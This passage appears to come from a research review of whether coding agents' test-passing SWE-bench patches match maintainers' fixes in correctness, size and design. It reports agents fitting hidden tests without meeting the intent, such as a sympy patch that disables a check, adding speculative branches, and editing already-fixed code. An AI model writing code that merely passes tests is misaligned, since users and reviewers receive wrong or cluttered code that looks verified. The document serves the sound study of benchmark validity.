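| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
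| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

METR warns that the horizon estimates are unstable because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length. It is confident only that the tests greatly overstate the horizons.

Many more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed both the tests and the review than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches for problems with core functionality. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with very little gain in acceptance. According to METR, this was mostly because patches that would have failed the tests now passed them but still had code-quality problems, and no other kind. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

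GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 (the three models had 60, 61 and 63 passing patches), but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. This is the study's best evidence that task tests miss differences in quality.

In the same comparison, Sonnet 4.5 passed slightly more tests than Opus 4 and wrote better code, which counts against the idea that quality must fall as agents get better at passing tests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published enough about its training to show what caused the difference between GPT-5 and the Anthropic models.

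### How many passing patches are simply wrong

Other audits checked only correctness, and they help show how much of the maintainers' dissatisfaction could come from errors. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), a study of SWE-bench submissions, summarises two of them. Aleithan and colleagues read 251 patches by an early GPT-4-based agent and found that 12.75% were incorrect but had passed the tests. Wang and colleagues examined three later systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that 7.8% of the passing patches were incorrect.

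Stricter tests give a higher figure. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used SWE-ABS, a strengthened version of the benchmark's tests, which by their count rejects 18.6% of the passing patches from 39 agents. But some of those rejections are unfair. Shen and colleagues had AI agents recheck the labels of 90 passing patches to the web framework Django, with each author checking 30 of them. Of the 60 patches that SWE-ABS had rejected, they reclassified eight as correct, mostly because the stricter test demanded a detail that the issue never specified, such as a helper's name. They also found three wrong patches among the 30 it had accepted.

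In these audits, the share of wrong patches ranged from about 8% to 19%, while METR's maintainers rejected about 61% of passing patches before any adjustment. The comparison is loose because the agents and projects differ, and maintainers may spot errors that even strict tests miss. Still, functional errors would have to be several times as common as the audits found to explain most of the rejections. A large part is probably due to code quality, together with the strictness that also led maintainers to reject a third of the human fixes.

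### How far the review resembled real code review

The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas the human fixes had already been through review. METR acknowledges this and doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable patches, or that it compared them with people under equal conditions. Its results therefore can't show how much work an agent would save a maintainer over several rounds of review. They bear more directly on what tests select for, because benchmarks and test-based rewards also score an agent's first submission.

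The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, which normally runs a project's tests and style checks on each pull request. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader and asked them to do their best. With continuous integration, an agent could have fixed failed style checks before a maintainer saw the patch, which might have prevented some of the code-quality rejections. The issues were also old, and standards may have changed since the original fixes. Both problems affected the reference patches too, so dividing by 0.68 should remove part of their effect.

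That correction may itself be biased, because the reference patches are in the projects' histories and a maintainer may have recognised some of them. If recognition made the reviewers more lenient, the true baseline is below 68% and the adjusted gap is too large. METR acknowledges that reviewers could have guessed the source of a patch. It found no sign that seeing an issue repeatedly made them harsher or more lenient.

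Some of METR's choices favoured the agents. It told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault that all four passing patches in the August study had, and it removed leftover debugging files. The reference patches in its sample also change only about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the August study, so there was little room for larger design mistakes.

There were only four reviewers, and only scikit-learn had more than one. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. The pytest figure could mean that the project has higher standards, that agents do worse on its code, or that its one reviewer was strict. But there was a gap in all three projects, so the overall result doesn't depend on one reviewer.

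The remaining objection concerns prompting. Epoch AI's set-up gave somewhat lower scores than the models' developers report, and METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the code-quality problems. If METR is right, the agents could already write better code but were not told to.

### Whether acceptance was improving

METR also reported that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the resolve rate. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Without GPT-5, which was not the leading model on the benchmark when it came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the resolve rate. METR treats the trend as weak evidence.

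Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much stronger conclusion from the same data, that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year." It compared three descriptions of the five models' acceptance rates: a rising line, a single step up around the end of 2024, and a constant. Each description was fitted to four of the models and used to predict the fifth, with each model left out in turn. The constant had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line.

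Five models are too few to support that conclusion, because the typical errors differ by only about 1.4 percentage points (11.4 for the line and 10.0 for the constant). Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also the only model released before 2025, so holding it out leaves no data for estimating the level before the step, and the post doesn't explain how it handled that case.

The method also puts the line at a disadvantage when Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the missing model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the next model, while the other four came out within about seven months of each other. A line fitted to those four has to extend eight months back beyond its data, so small errors in its slope become large errors in the prediction.

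The size of this disadvantage follows from the release dates. Suppose that acceptance truly rises along a straight line by b points a year, and that each model's measured rate scatters around the line with a standard deviation of σ. The expected squared error under this procedure is then about

2.4σ² for the fitted line, and 1.25σ² + 0.31b² for the constant.

The constant has the lower expected error whenever b is less than about 1.9σ. With 95 tasks per model and an acceptance rate near 23%, chance alone makes σ roughly 4 points. The constant would therefore tend to have the lower error even if acceptance were rising by 8 points a year, or from about 16% to 27% over the study period. Because this method would probably miss an improvement of that size, it can't show that acceptance didn't improve.

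Entropic Thoughts is right that the data show no clear rise in acceptance during 2025. But the 2025 models span only seven months, and METR saw code quality improve between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

### Models released in 2026

No comparable maintainer review of later models seems to have appeared. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the agent company behind SWE-1.5. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers built from projects they look after. For each task, a maintainer wrote down what a patch must do before they would merge it. The benchmark checks patches against these criteria using tests, size limits and an LLM judge. A patch that fails any requirement marked as a blocker scores zero, and other patches are scored on the criteria they meet.

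In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores don't continue METR's series because the maintainers never read the agents' patches, there is no baseline from human patches reviewed in the same way, and either a functional error or bad design can result in a zero. Cognition, which runs the benchmark, also sells coding agents. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later version of the benchmark also gives zero to runs that looked up solutions on the internet.

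One of its tasks gives a clear example of a design fault in a 2026 model's patches. The issue asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints a C++ program's warnings to the standard error stream, and asks that the program use it for every warning. Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer's criteria require all the lines of a warning to go through one call to the new function. Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through `LOG_WARNING()` and printed the rest directly to the error stream.

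The output is identical today, so both versions would pass a test of the program's behaviour. Lu and colleagues object that each place where the agent's version prints a warning depends on the function always writing to that stream. If a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen.

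## How agents' patches differ from the maintainers' own fixes

METR's four maintainers reviewed about 300 agent patches, and few projects could spare even that much time. But every SWE-bench task comes with a fix that maintainers accepted, so researchers can automatically compare thousands of agents' patches with these reference patches. They have compared what the two patches do, how large they are, and how much of each is needed to pass the tests.

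### Tests that separate two patches

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, compared the behaviour of agents' patches with that of the maintainers' fixes. They used 877 test-passing patches that CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands wrote for SWE-bench Verified. They ran every test file in each project and found that 68 of the patches were wrong, the 7.8% mentioned earlier. To find differences that the developers' tests miss, they built PatchDiff, which compares an agent's patch with the maintainers' fix by writing new tests that one passes and the other fails.

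Suppose PatchDiff compares two fixes for the date bug, using the helper patch as the reference for the patch that handles only eight-character dates. It first runs the accounting program's existing tests on both versions and records each chain of calls from a test to a function that either patch changed. The first program function in each chain becomes a target, so if a test calls `import_invoice`, which calls `parse_date`, the target is `import_invoice`. Developers already test that function directly, so they probably have definite expectations of what it should do.

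PatchDiff then gives a language model (GPT-4o mini in this study) both patches, the surrounding code and an example of each call chain, and prompts it to write tests of the target that only one patch passes. The model makes ten attempts at each of up to ten targets, and may repair tests that fail on both patches. For the date bug, a test that imports an invoice dated "2026-3-17" would distinguish the patches. PatchDiff runs each candidate test 20 times on each patch, and keeps it only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

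Tests like this would expose the copy patch only if an existing test calls `parse_date` directly. That function would then be a target itself, and it still crashes on short dates after the copy patch.

PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed every developer test. PatchDiff can miss differences, so the true share is probably higher. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), two language models that read the patches without running them flagged 62% and 66% of resolved patches as functionally different from the reference. They flagged newer models' patches more often. These figures are weaker evidence than PatchDiff's because the labels aren't backed by failing tests.

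Wang and colleagues read 77 of the 260 patches by hand to see how they differed from the reference.

| Difference in behaviour | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches change the same behaviour, in different ways | 36 |
| The agent's patch changes something that the reference leaves alone | 21 |
| The two patches have no change in behaviour in common | 16 |
| The reference patch changes something that the agent's leaves alone | 4 |

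The agents added behaviour about five times as often as they omitted it. In 13 of the 21 cases of added behaviour, the agent's patch handled situations, such as special inputs, that the maintainers' patch did not.

The researchers judged 22 of the 77 patches wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51. Eleven of the wrong patches broke something that had worked, six fixed the bug for only some inputs, three made an unrelated change in behaviour, and two contained plain coding errors. Eight of the 22 were wrong because of behaviour they added, so at least eight of the 21 patches with added behaviour were wrong, compared with at most 14 of the other 56.

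One of the wrong patches is for sympy, a mathematics library. A user had switched off automatic evaluation and tried to create the point (1, 2), but sympy raised an error about imaginary coordinates. In this mode, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part returns a value that Python treats as true, whatever the number. The maintainers changed the check for imaginary coordinates to test whether the imaginary part is non-zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. The user's point now works, but sympy also accepts the point (*i*, 1), which it should reject. PatchDiff's test creates that point.

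If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 differing patches are wrong. Another 23 failed the developers' tests without PatchDiff flagging them, so about 97 of the 877 passing patches, or 11%, are wrong, which inflates the agents' resolve rates by about six percentage points. If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions against counting every difference as an error for this reason. *Decided or Open?* (2026) makes the converse point that leaderboards report the most favourable value in the range, because they count every patch that no test has refuted as resolved.

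### How a patch can fit tests that the agent never saw

Researchers in automatic program repair call a patch "overfitting" when it satisfies the tests but not the intention behind them. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) attributes the term to Smith and colleagues, who worked on earlier repair tools that had access to the tests and looked for any change that made them pass. Qi and colleagues found that most of the resulting patches amounted to deleting the faulty feature.

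SWE-bench hides its tests, so an agent can't write its patch to fit them directly. But it can read the issue, which the maintainers also had when they wrote the hidden test. The user reports one input that fails, the maintainers test that input or a very similar one, and the agent makes that input work. CodeStory's agent didn't need to see the hidden test for its sympy patch to pass, because neither the issue nor the test included a point that sympy should still reject.

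*SWE-ABS* (2026), which introduced the strengthened tests that Shen and colleagues later rechecked, describes a similar case. The original test used only text passwords, and 25 patches passed it even though they didn't convert other values to text as they needed to. They failed when a test supplied a non-text password.

An agent's patch can also miss a change that the maintainers made elsewhere in the program. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django task about `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to show on a web page. The maintainers' fix also had to adjust `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links and depends on the escaped text. The hidden test checks only the output of `escape()`, so a patch that leaves `urlize()` unchanged passes. This is partly a design matter, because whoever changes a shared function has to know what relies on it.

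Tests written from the issue alone have the same weakness. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), one tool wrote patches and another wrote tests from the issues. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the patches for 229 tasks passed these generated tests, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the hidden tests or the project's existing ones. With GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%. An agent that stops as soon as its own tests pass will therefore submit a fair number of wrong patches, and the hidden tests will catch only the errors they check for.

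A reward based on tests misses whatever the tests miss. Training with that reward would have given CodeStory's sympy patch full credit and reinforced whatever habit led the agent to disable a check that was giving a false alarm.

### When a difference is not a fault

The 51 undecided patches mostly differ from the reference in details the issue didn't specify. In one, for the plotting library matplotlib, a user could not save a figure with pickle, Python's tool for writing objects to a file, because the figure held a reference to its on-screen canvas. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas when saving and leaves it empty after loading, which Wang and colleagues call common practice. The maintainers instead made the code look up the canvas each time it needs it, so the canvas is still available after loading. The issue didn't specify whether this was required. A matplotlib maintainer could probably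 have answered immediately, but neither the agent nor the researchers could consult one.

The reference patch is sometimes worse than the agent's. In another sympy issue, the code that writes out Python tuples (fixed lists of values in parentheses) omitted the comma that Python needs after the value in a one-element tuple, as in `(x,)`. The maintainers' fix added a comma to every tuple, while LearnByInteract's patch left empty tuples alone. Judging from the code that Wang and colleagues print, the reference patch would write an empty tuple as `(,)`, which isn't valid Python.

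Hidden tests can also fail patches over harmless differences. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used two language models to look for tasks whose tests check requirements that the description never states. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. One of the models then loosened the tests of flagged tasks, and 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed now passed. Some of these patches may be wrong and pass only because the tests are looser, but the figures are consistent with OpenAI's finding that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken.

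Resemblance to the developers' work is still a useful sign of correctness on average. *RACE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of feature requests, compares agents' reasoning with a reference account of how developers approached the same change. When patches applied cleanly but failed the tests, the agents' reasoning covered 35.7% less of that account than it did for successful patches, and included 94.1% more steps that were not in it. Even for successful patches, the reasoning didn't cover the whole account, so an agent can work differently from the developers and still get a correct result.

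### Patch size

In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) measured the successful patches of 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. For each task, they divided the number of changed lines by the number in the reference patch, then averaged the ratios for each system. All 28 systems changed more lines on average than the maintainers. The median system changed 121.78% more, or about 2.2 times as many.

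The median system also added 44% more cyclomatic complexity than the reference patches did. This measure counts the separate paths through the code, so the increase suggests that the system's patches contain more logic, not just more text. But six of the 28 systems added less complexity than the reference patches.

The line counts exaggerate the problem for two reasons. Averages of ratios are very sensitive to small fixes. If the reference patch changes two lines and the agent makes the same fix but adds a 30-line test, the agent's patch counts as 16 times as large. SWE-bench also stores the maintainers' tests separately from the reference patch, so an agent's tests count towards the size of its patch but the maintainers' tests do not. The four systems with the largest excesses, all above 1,000%, were also the four that most often left tests or bug-reproduction scripts in their patches.

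Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, separated these kinds of change in patches from 18 models, all running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the reference patch, close to what Luo and colleagues found. The ratio fell to 1.09 outside test files, and to 0.86 when they also left out documentation, comments and formatting, so the median model changed slightly fewer lines of code than the maintainers did.

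The extra tests also catch bugs. Goel and colleagues inserted 1,962 small artificial bugs into agents' code for 271 tasks. The tests the agents added caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the task tests. Maintainers might still find an agent's tests badly placed or repetitive, but most wouldn't reject a patch for including them.

### Reverting a patch block by block

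A patch's size does not determine whether all of its code is needed, so Goel and colleagues asked which parts of a patch the tests require. A simplified version of their method follows.

1. Take a patch that passes its task tests and split it into blocks. A block is a run of neighbouring changed lines, and a new file counts as a single block.
2. Sort the blocks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and comments or formatting.
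3. Undo one block, leave the rest of the patch in place, and rerun the task tests.
4. If a test now fails, call the block needed. If every test still passes, call it unneeded.
5. Restore the block and repeat for the next one.
6. Divide the number of needed code blocks by the number of all code blocks to give the patch a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent fixes `parse_date`, adds a log message in a second place, and adds a check that the date is text in a third. Undoing the fix makes the invoice test fail, but undoing either addition doesn't. Only one of the three blocks is needed, so the patch scores 0.33.

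Goel and colleagues graded the reference patches in the same way and used the average score of those patches as the baseline. A perfect score wouldn't be a sensible standard, because maintainers also write code that their tests don't check.

They applied the method to 7,660 successful runs, 6,728 on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark of 113 long tasks in five programming languages (unrelated to the 2025 agent DeepSWE-Preview). On SWE-bench Verified, the agents' patches scored 0.887 on average and the maintainers' reference patches 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models scored significantly higher than the reference patches, and four showed no clear difference. The other three, all versions of Gemini Flash, scored lower, at 0.77 to 0.79. On DeepSWE, the agents' patches averaged 0.797 and the reference patches 0.785, and no model scored significantly higher than the reference patches.

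These averages look high partly because a patch with only one code block automatically scores 1, since undoing that block brings the bug back. Half of the reference patches on SWE-bench Verified have just one block. Among patches with several blocks, the agents still scored slightly higher, averaging about 0.75 to the maintainers' 0.729. On average, roughly a quarter of the blocks in such a patch could be removed without any test failing, whoever wrote it.

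Goel and colleagues found that agents write no more unneeded code than people, but they also published the checks that weaken this finding. The finding suits their employer, Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

### How the comparison depends on the check

When every code block counts equally, 33% of the blocks in the maintainers' own patches are not needed to pass the task tests. The tests probably leave much useful code unchecked, since maintainers are unlikely to have merged that much useless code. The effect is stronger on SWE-bench Pro, where Goel and colleagues graded patches from two models. The maintainers' patches for the same tasks, which are larger, scored only 0.48 to 0.50, meaning that only about half of their blocks are needed to pass the task tests.

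For SWE-bench Verified, the researchers added a stricter check modelled on PatchDiff. A language model wrote short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They ran these scripts on the full patch, on the patch with one block undone, and on the version with the maintainers' fix. If the tests don't need a block but it changes behaviour in the same way as the maintainers' fix, the block counts as needed.

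The scripts covered 3,559 of the agents' apparently unneeded blocks. Of these, 3,151 (89%) changed what the program does, for instance by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to the tested ones. The remaining 11% had no visible effect. Reviewers therefore can't skim most of this code, because they have to decide whether to accept the changes in behaviour.

In 1,263 of the 3,559 cases, the reference patch behaved like the agent's full patch, so the stricter check reclassified the block as needed. In 1,586 cases, the reference patch behaved like the agent's patch without the block, so the agent had added something the maintainers had not. The check reclassified a much larger share of the maintainers' own blocks as needed, 363 of the 432 it examined.

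| A block counts as needed if undoing it | Agents | Maintainers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails the task tests | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| fails the tests, or removes behaviour that the reference patch also has | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
| fails the tests, or changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

Under the stricter check, the agents go from a small lead over the maintainers to a clear deficit. Twelve of the 18 models score significantly below the maintainers, and none scores above them. But this check favours the maintainers by design. Their patch is the reference patch, so any block of theirs that changes behaviour automatically agrees with it, and their score is the same in the last two rows. An agent that makes the date helper accept slashes as well gets credit for this only if the maintainers did the same in the same patch.

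The fairest row to use depends mostly on how many of those 1,586 additions the maintainers would have wanted. Goel and colleagues prepared a set of blocks for people to label but have not collected the labels. At least eight of the 21 additions in PatchDiff's sample were harmful, which is a reason for some caution about these. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that agents write much more unneeded code than maintainers, or the claim that they write less.

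### Unneeded code and resolve rate

Models that resolved more tasks on SWE-bench Verified did not consistently leave more or less unneeded code. Goel and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a model's resolve rate and the share of its code that was needed, on a scale from −1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings). It was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both resolved about 81% of the tasks, but Sonnet 5 left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task, while the Gemini model left 1.23.

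On DeepSWE's longer tasks, the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. It was still −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model solved. This fits the idea that an agent can raise its chance of passing by adding branches for situations the hidden tests might cover.

The correlation also fits a less worrying explanation. The DeepSWE scores depend only on the task tests, and the method counts useful code that no test checks as unneeded. A model that builds features more completely would pass more often and also write more of this code. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 each solved about 65% of the DeepSWE tasks but left less unneeded code than the average model did on the same tasks, so a high resolve rate doesn't require clutter. The 17 models come from four companies and several are closely related, so the correlation can't show what effect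 training on test results has.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in patch size. Patches from the 12 highest-ranked systems were on average 223% larger than the reference patches, compared with 118% for the 12 lowest-ranked. Patches from systems that revise their work repeatedly were 406% larger, compared with 96% for the other systems. These figures include tests and scripts, so they are a poor measure of how much extra code the higher-ranked systems write.

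### Asking for less and removing the excess

Luo and colleagues found little sign that telling an agent to keep its patch small makes the patch smaller. Systems whose prompts explicitly asked for minimal changes exceeded the reference by 209% on average, and systems with no such instruction by 191%. But the study compared different systems, and some developers may have added the instruction because their agent's patches were too large, so the comparison can't show what the same agent would do without it.

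In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the reference patch in advance, and then gave agents the original issue as if the bug were still there. The agents should have left the code alone, but the five models tested changed it in 35 to 65% of cases. The tasks' tests would accept most of these edits, because the bug is already fixed and an edit fails only if it breaks something.

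When a prompt told agents to reproduce the bug first, and then either fix it or leave the code unchanged, the share of correct decisions to do nothing rose from 65.0% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 88.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug without mentioning that they could leave the code unchanged made no difference to Sonnet 4.6's results and made GPT-5.4 mini's worse. The agents apparently needed to be told that they could do nothing, which gives some support to METR's view that better prompts would fix many quality problems.

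However, the prompt also made agents more likely to miss necessary fixes. In a second experiment, the code already contained an incorrect fix, so it did need a change. When the prompt was just the issue, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the prompt also allowed them to do nothing, those shares rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

Another approach is to remove unneeded code after the agent has finished. Goel and colleagues traced each of 3,987 unneeded code blocks to the step in which the agent wrote it. They found that agents wrote 83% of the blocks while constructing the fix itself, and only 154 blocks while exploring, reproducing or probing the bug. Stopping an agent when its own tests first passed therefore hardly changed the result. Before the main experiments, the researchers had registered the expectation that the excess would be left over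 from debugging, which would have made it easy to remove.

They also tried two ways of trimming a finished patch, and judged the removals by the stricter check. In a self-audit, a model is given the complete patch, tries to justify each change, and drops those it can't. In pruning, a program undoes each block in turn and leaves it out if the available tests still pass.

| Method | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Unneeded blocks removed | Patches still passing |
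|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's existing tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

The self-audit is conservative but misses most of the excess. Pruning finds about two thirds of it, but more than half of what it removes was needed. The 89.1% figure also overstates how safe pruning is. Pruning ran on only 2,495 patches, because the others had no usable test command. Of those 2,495, 1,468 contained a single code block, which the program never removes. Pruning could therefore have damaged only the other 1,027 patches, and it broke about a quarter of them.

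Pruning fails because it relies on incomplete tests. Most of the needed blocks it removed implement behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the project's existing tests exercise. Luo and colleagues found a related trade-off when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten other agents' patches. The patches became much shorter, but each of the four agents lost 29 to 44 of its resolved tasks, or 8 to 15%. A smaller model that they trained specifically to shorten patches avoided most of that loss.

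### Needed code in the wrong place

Reverting blocks can show that a patch contains too much, but not that it is badly designed. The copy patch for the date bug has two code blocks, the new parser in the import file and the changed line that calls it. If the grader reverts the first, the import calls a function that doesn't exist. If it reverts the second, the import goes back to the old helper and crashes on "2026-3-7". The tests need both blocks, so the copy patch scores a perfect 1, the same as the helper patch.

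The same would be true of the grapheme function in METR's first review. The agent's `findAllBreaks` helper partly duplicates an existing one, but the new function can't work without it. CodeStory's sympy patch would also do well, because undoing the condition that disables the check brings the original error back. In each case the tests can't pass without some code that solves the problem, and the method doesn't show whether the agent chose the right code.

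Undoing one block at a time also causes smaller errors. If an agent adds a function and a call to it, neither of which is needed, undoing the function alone breaks the call, so only the call is counted as unneeded.

Goel and colleagues found that 2,607 of the 14,591 code blocks in agents' patches (18%) lay outside every function that the reference patch had touched. The method flagged about 62% of these as unneeded. The remaining blocks, roughly 1,000, were needed to pass the tests. Some will be reasonable alternatives to the maintainers' fix, like the matplotlib patch, and others will be workarounds at the point where an error appeared. Telling them apart requires knowing how the maintainers want the code organised, which isn't stated in the task tests or the reference patch.

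## Whether test-passing patches follow the design rules stated in code review

Maintainers state their rules for organising code mostly in comments on each other's pull requests. Two benchmarks from 2026 collect rules from these comments and check whether agents' patches follow them. SWE-Shield uses language models for the check, while SWE-Gate uses tests.

### How SWE-Shield turns comments into rules

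Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, built SWE-Shield from two projects in SWE-bench Verified (Django and sympy) and four in SWE-bench Pro. They looked for design constraints and left out plain bug reports and simple style rules.

1. For each benchmark issue, take the pull request that fixed it and the 20 others whose titles and changed files resemble it most.
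2. Give a language model the review comments, six at a time, and have it list each design suggestion with the reviewer's reason.
3. Compare the first and final versions of the lines that each suggestion refers to. A language model decides whether the author carried out the suggestion. Rejected suggestions stay in the collection as possible alternatives.
4. Group the suggestions that concern the same problem, and have a language model merge each group into one constraint. It describes the problem, the acceptable ways to solve it and the conditions under which each applies.

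A reviewer of the accounting program might once have written, "Please don't parse the date here, use `parse_date`." The resulting constraint would require developers to use that shared helper whenever a module reads a date from text.

This produced 10,885 constraints. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 374 and accepted 90.4% of them. Yu and colleagues then linked each issue to constraints from the review of the pull request that fixed it, and to constraints from other pull requests if the constraint's wording resembled a description of the reference patch. Annotators read all 2,458 links and kept 1,787 constraints for 495 issues, an average of 3.6 per issue.

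Three language models judge each patch against each of its constraints. They would label the helper patch "satisfied" and the copy patch "violated". They would label a patch that only changes the layout of the payroll page "neutral", because the rule about dates doesn't apply to it. The verdict on a constraint is "satisfied" or "violated" if at least two of the three models choose that label, and "neutral" otherwise. The patch as a whole counts as violating if it breaks any constraint, and as satisfying if at least one constraint applies and it follows all that do.

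### How often the agents followed the rules

Yu and colleagues ran seven combinations of agent and model without showing them the constraints. The table gives the percentage of tasks with each result.

| Agent and model | Benchmark | Passes tests | Follows all applicable rules | Breaks a rule | No rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pro | 13.4 | 41.5 | 39.9 | 18.6 |
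| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | Pro | 18.2 | 40.7 | 43.1 | 16.2 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | Pro | 30.4 | 41.1 | 39.1 | 19.8 |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 42.7 | 50.2 | 37.2 | 12.6 |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | Verified | 70.2 | 32.6 | 43.4 | 24.0 |
| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 73.8 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 24.2 |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 77.0 | 42.8 | 36.2 | 21.0 |

The paper swaps the satisfaction and violation rates given above for GPT-5, but only the order above matches its breakdown by test result. The paper's text also gives Live-SWE-agent's pass rate as 75.95% and the highest violation rate as 45.85%, while its table gives 76.95% and 43.39%. These discrepancies don't change the overall findings.

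Pass rates on the Pro tasks differ by a factor of three between models, but the rates at which their patches satisfy the design rules are within ten percentage points of each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely fixed the problem, but it followed the rules about as often as GPT-5 did.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes agents look worse than scoring each rule separately would. If an agent had an 80% chance of following each rule, independent of the others, it would break at least one rule in about 49% of tasks where three rules apply.

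The paper's breakdown by test result is easy to misread. It has separate columns for patches that pass the tests and satisfy the design rules ("P&S"), patches that pass but violate them ("P&V"), and the two matching groups of failing patches. Live-SWE-agent scores 34.57% under P&S and 42.39% under P&V. Dividing the P&V figure by the pass rate suggests that 55% of its passing patches break a rule.

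But the two "V" columns add up to 57.2%, the sum of the agent's violation rate (36.21%) and its neutral rate (20.99%), so they include patches to which no rule applied. If all the neutral patches passed the tests, 21.4% of tasks have a patch that passes and breaks a rule. Some neutral patches must have passed, because they cover 21.0% of tasks and the failing "V" column covers only 14.8%. If as few as possible passed, 36.2% of tasks have a patch that passes and breaks a rule. So between 28% and 47% of Live-SWE-agent's passing patches broke a rule.

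For the two agents that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, the upper limit on the share of passing patches that break a rule is also just below half. If neutral verdicts are equally common among passing and failing patches that didn't satisfy the rules, the estimated share is between 35% and 44% for all seven agents. These shares are large, but the table doesn't show that most passing patches break a rule.

### Whether passing goes with compliance

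Yu and colleagues also examined whether passing patches follow the rules more often than failing ones. They used Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). For a two-by-two table, V is √(χ²/n), where n is the number of patches and χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if passing the tests and following the rules were unrelated.

Lingxi has the highest value, 0.1157. Of its 170 passing patches, 62 (36%) satisfied the rules, compared with 17 (24%) of its 72 failing patches. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). The other six values are between 0 and 0.07.

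Yu and colleagues write that they excluded neutral cases from this test, but the percentages in their breakdown exactly reproduce all seven published values when neutral patches are counted with the violations. The test therefore compares patches that satisfied the rules with all other patches, including those to which no rule applied.

Passing the tests is weakly associated with following the design rules. In six of the seven runs, passing patches satisfied the rules more often than failing ones, and the average difference is about five percentage points. The same tasks recur across agents, so the seven runs are not independent evidence.

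The competition explanation predicts that good design makes a patch less likely to pass. These figures don't show that effect, but they don't rule it out, because they don't compare patches within the same task, and differences in task difficulty could hide it.

Errors in either measurement would also push V towards zero. If the judges mislabelled 19% of patches at random, and about half of all patches satisfied the rules, the measured association would be 62% of the true one. Correcting for this would raise Lingxi's V to only about 0.19. Faulty task tests, which OpenAI found in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro, weaken the measured association further.

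### How reliable the judges are

The 19% comes from the paper's own check, in which two developers examined the judges' verdicts on 318 patches. The developers and the judges agreed in 80.8% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.7934, which Yu and colleagues describe as substantial agreement.

Kappa corrects for lucky agreement. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

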